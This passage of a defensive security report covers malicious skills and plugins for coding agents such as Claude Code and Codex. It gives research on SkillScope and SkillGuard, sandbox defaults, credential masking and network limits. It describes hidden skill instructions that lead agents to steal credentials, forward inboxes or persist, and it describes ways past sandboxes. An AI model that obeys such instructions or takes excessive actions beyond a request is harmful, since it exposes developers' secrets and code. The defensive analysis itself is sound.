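- When a company delivers settings through several channels, Claude Code by default applies the highest-ranked one and ignores most settings from the others, without a warning.
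- Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read a policy file stored on the developer's laptop.

The marketplace restriction also covers only marketplaces. A developer can still copy a skill's folder by hand or open a project that contains one.

Reviewing takes the most work, and the prose in skills makes it slow. Kapner suggests looking for instructions to read files unrelated to the task, send data somewhere, override the user's wishes or hide a step from the user. A legitimate skill may contain some of these, so the reviewer has to judge whether the skill's purpose justifies them.

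Reviewers can fix some flawed skills instead of rejecting them. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner recommends a patch, a different setting or a replacement for each problem. The researchers tried its recommendations on 55 findings. For 47 of them, the change blocked the attack in all three attempts and the skill still worked. Six changes worked partially, and they couldn't test the other two. A company that patches a skill then has to maintain its own copy.

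### Waiting before accepting a release

A company can also refuse to install any release until it is, say, a day old. That delay would have blocked the malicious Nx packages, the Cline release and the altered Claude Code extension, since each was available for less than 12 hours. Even a month's wait would not have stopped TrojanPony, which ran for months before AIR reported it.

Waiting to install a new release works only if someone else examines it in the meantime. Automated monitoring can do some of this, as StepSecurity's did with the Cline release. The delay also has to start when the file last changed. If it starts on the version's release date, an attacker can avoid it by replacing the file behind an older version.

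The same rule holds back security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through. Whoever approves the exceptions must be able to tell a real fix from a fake one.

### SkillScope and least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975. The US standards institute NIST includes it in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must draw on and that is voluntary for most private companies. The principle is hard to apply to skills because the access a skill needs can change with each request.

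A marketplace or company can use SkillScope, the tool with which Wu and colleagues found excessive actions, to rewrite a skill before anyone installs it:

1. SkillScope compares test requests that need the action with those that don't.
2. It turns the difference into a condition, for example that the user must have asked to send the report.
3. It puts the condition in front of the action in SKILL.md.
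4. If the action is inside a script, it splits the script so that the agent can run the rest separately.

The researchers rewrote 95 skills in which SkillScope had correctly found excessive actions. The number of cases in which an action exceeded a particular request fell from 472 to 54, or by 88.56%. SkillScope had missed another 35 cases in its test set. If those stayed unchanged, the overall reduction was about 82%.

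The rewritten skills completed all 249 legitimate test tasks. When the researchers simply deleted the excessive actions, the skills completed only 144. But SkillScope also generated and successfully ran 249 tasks during its analysis, so the researchers probably tested the conditions on the same requests used to derive them. New requests might cause more failures.

The skills also took fewer excessive actions in commercial agents. Of the 279 actions, 34 still occurred in Claude Code, 29 in Codex, 38 in Cursor and 27 in Trae.

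SkillScope's conditions instruct the model but don't block its actions. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining cases to agents overlooking a condition in a long file. They don't present SkillScope as a general malware detector. Analysing and rewriting a skill took about 47,000 tokens on average, and a marketplace would have to repeat the process for each new version.

### SkillGuard

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, enforce limits while the agent works. Their system does roughly what the name of the allowed-tools field suggests:

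1. Each skill comes with a manifest, a list of permissions such as reading files or posting to the web. An entry can allow an action, require confirmation or forbid it, and can limit it to the project folder.
2. A hook intercepts each tool call and matches it to a permission.
3. For a shell command, a second model reads the command and any project scripts it uses, and works out which permissions they need.
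4. SkillGuard blocks actions that the manifest doesn't cover.

The researchers tested it on 50 skills from *Skill-Inject*. Each skill had one version with a malicious instruction that blended into the text and another in which the malicious instruction was obvious. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded, without → with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks that succeeded, without → with | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with |
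|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

Codex gained the most protection from SkillGuard but completed 32 of 41 tasks with it, down from 40. A developer who lost one task in five would probably turn SkillGuard off, though Pan and colleagues call the decrease slight. Codex's runs also took almost twice as long, averaging 365 seconds instead of 190. Across the three agents, SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7%. All three models were small, so the results don't show how much protection SkillGuard would add to a stronger model that refuses more attacks by itself.

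Some attacks succeeded because they needed only the permissions the skill already had. One skill could send email, and the malicious instruction was to forward the whole inbox. Another could edit documents, and the attack changed the text of a document. A narrower permission, such as a list of approved recipients, might stop the first attack, but the second used only the access that a document-editing skill needs.

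The experiment also used honest manifests, which two researchers wrote by hand from the safe versions of the skills. A malicious author could write a manifest that requests all the access an attack needs. SkillGuard would therefore help most when a reviewer has approved the manifest and an attacker later changes the skill but not the manifest.

Pan and colleagues ran their test with every permission in the manifest approved. They expect real users to stop more attacks by refusing some permissions, but approval fatigue makes a large improvement doubtful.

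### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox limits a program whether or not anyone has recognised it as malicious. The two best-documented coding agents have different defaults:

| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for the model's shell commands | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | Typically the current workspace |
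| What they can read | Almost the whole computer, including credential files | Users can block chosen files, such as .env |
| Network access | Each new destination needs approval | Off |

The Claude Code column applies when the sandbox is on. Anthropic offers the sandbox on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, but not on Windows itself. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An administrator can require the sandbox and make Claude Code exit when it is unavailable.

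OpenAI separates the sandbox from the rules about when Codex must ask the user. In its lower-risk preset for local work, Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. These requests go to the user by default, but the user can choose an automatic reviewer instead. A "full access" setting removes both the sandbox and the prompts. OpenAI does not allow its own staff to use that setting, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

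These sandboxes cover only part of an add-on. A script that Claude runs for a skill stays inside the sandbox, but an MCP server or command hook that a plugin starts runs outside it with the developer's full access. Codex's sandbox had a similar gap in January 2026.

Claude can also ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user decides, but if the user has already given that command standing approval, it reruns without a new prompt. A strict setting turns this option off. Some tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox, so developers who need them have to make exceptions that let those commands run with full access.

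The sandbox does protect the files from which Claude Code loads its settings, skills and MCP servers. Unlike the SANDWORM_MODE malware, a sandboxed script therefore can't add an MCP server that would start outside the sandbox in the next session.

### Putting the whole agent behind a boundary

To contain MCP servers and hooks as well, the developer has to run the entire agent inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this:

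| Option | What it isolates | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime, a test-stage tool from Anthropic | The whole Claude Code process and what it starts | Low |
| Container | The development environment | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system | High |
| Anthropic's cloud sessions | A complete operating system on Anthropic's servers | None, but needs a subscription |

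A container is an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it gives stronger separation, but it takes more work.

How well the sandbox contains an add-on depends on its settings. Claude Code needs to write to its own settings folder, so a developer who runs it inside the sandbox runtime has to allow this. Unless the developer blocks writes to the sensitive files in that folder, an add-on could plant a hook there that runs without restrictions the next time Claude Code starts outside the sandbox.

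Claude Code's settings can enforce only Anthropic's built-in sandbox. A company that wants everyone to use containers has to use another method, such as its device management software, to prevent staff from running Claude Code outside them.

### Outbound network limits

An add-on that can read a secret but not send it out does much less harm. With Claude Code's sandbox on, shell commands connect through a *proxy*, a program that passes on their traffic and checks each destination against an approved list. In auto mode, Claude names the destinations a command needs, a classifier reviews them, and access ends when the command does.

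Codex users can also list addresses to allow or block. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* allows GitHub, blocks a tracking site and makes .env files unreadable. Docker's local sandboxes are stricter by default. According to the company's *Default security posture*, they block ordinary outbound connections unless a rule allows the destination.

A list of permitted destinations doesn't block malicious traffic to a service on the list. The Nx malware uploaded the data it stole to GitHub, which most developers need. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let attackers send data out, and its proxy doesn't normally inspect the contents of encrypted connections.

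Strict limits also interfere with ordinary work. Many database programs and the plain ssh command can't connect through Claude Code's proxy, even to an approved address. Developers then have to run these commands outside the sandbox, without its protection.

### Keeping credentials out of the session

If the session never contains a key, an add-on can't copy it. Claude Code's sandbox can do this by *masking*:

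1. The user or an administrator lists a credential and the services that may receive it.
2. A sandboxed command sees a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key.
3. When the command contacts a permitted service, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key.

A script gains nothing by stealing the placeholder, but during the session it can use the real key through the proxy, for example to delete files at a permitted service. The key's permissions therefore still need to be narrow.

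Masking takes careful set-up. It relies on an experimental feature that lets the proxy read encrypted traffic. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to mask, so any the user forgets stay readable. If a user masks part of a file with a search pattern that doesn't match, commands can read the real file by default. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them, so tools that need those files stop working in the sandbox.

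Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in its cloud sessions. A proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine, and the session gets a more limited credential for the repository.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. They don't help much against malware that uses the credential immediately, and an attacker who controls the login that issues them can request new ones, as in the intrusion Google Cloud described.

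### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch an add-on that has passed every earlier check. In Kaspersky's test, only a network sensor revealed the theft. But a company needs to know what an add-on normally does to recognise unusual activity. Kapner asks plugin maintainers to publish a list of what their plugin reads and which commands send data out, along with a plan for handling a compromise.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the hooks SkillGuard uses to check tool calls could also log what data each skill accessed. The log would miss what an MCP server does in its own process, which needs operating system or network monitoring.

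Detection helps only if someone then revokes the stolen credentials, and revocation was slow after the Nx attack. Agent session logs also need protection because they may contain secrets, as the attack on Cursor's marketplace showed.

### One malicious skill in three set-ups

Suppose a developer installs a skill that promises to tidy a project's documentation. It tells the agent to run a script that searches for credentials and source code, sends them to an attacker and tries to remain active in later sessions. The marketplace's scanner missed it, and the agent follows the instruction. Compare three places where this could happen:

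1. **An open workstation.** The agent runs under the developer's account without a sandbox.
2. **A container without credentials.** The agent and its add-ons run in a container that can read and change one project folder. The folder contains no secrets. The only credential inside is the login the agent needs to reach its model, and outbound connections are unrestricted.
3. **The same container with restricted traffic.** It can connect only to the model's provider and the company's package registry.

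| What the skill can still reach | Open workstation | Container without credentials | Container with restricted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's source code | Read, change and send | Read, change and send | Read and change |
| Other projects and personal files | Read, change and send | Nothing | Nothing |
| SSH, cloud and registry keys | Read and send | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent's login to its model | Read and send | Read and send | Read, and use from inside |
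| The attacker's server | Yes | Yes | No direct connection |
| Company servers | With the developer's logins | Those on the same network, without the developer's logins | Only the package registry |
| Later sessions | Files and settings anywhere in the account | The project folder and whatever the container keeps | The same |

Removing the credentials prevents the most far-reaching thefts, but an attacker can still steal the source code. Restricting outbound traffic blocks the direct route for sending the code out, though it could still leave through a permitted service that accepts uploads. Even with both measures in place, the model's provider receives whatever the agent reads.

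Each restriction slows the developer's work. The developer has to upload finished changes from outside the container if it has no GitHub credential. Somebody also has to approve each new service the project needs when the container's network traffic is restricted.

In both containers, the skill can still change the project. If the developer later runs the altered code on the workstation, it has full access, as in the first column. The developer should run the tests inside the container and review the changes before using the code outside it. The review must include the project's git hooks, which a normal list of code changes doesn't show. Alternatively, the developer can make the hooks folder read-only in the container.
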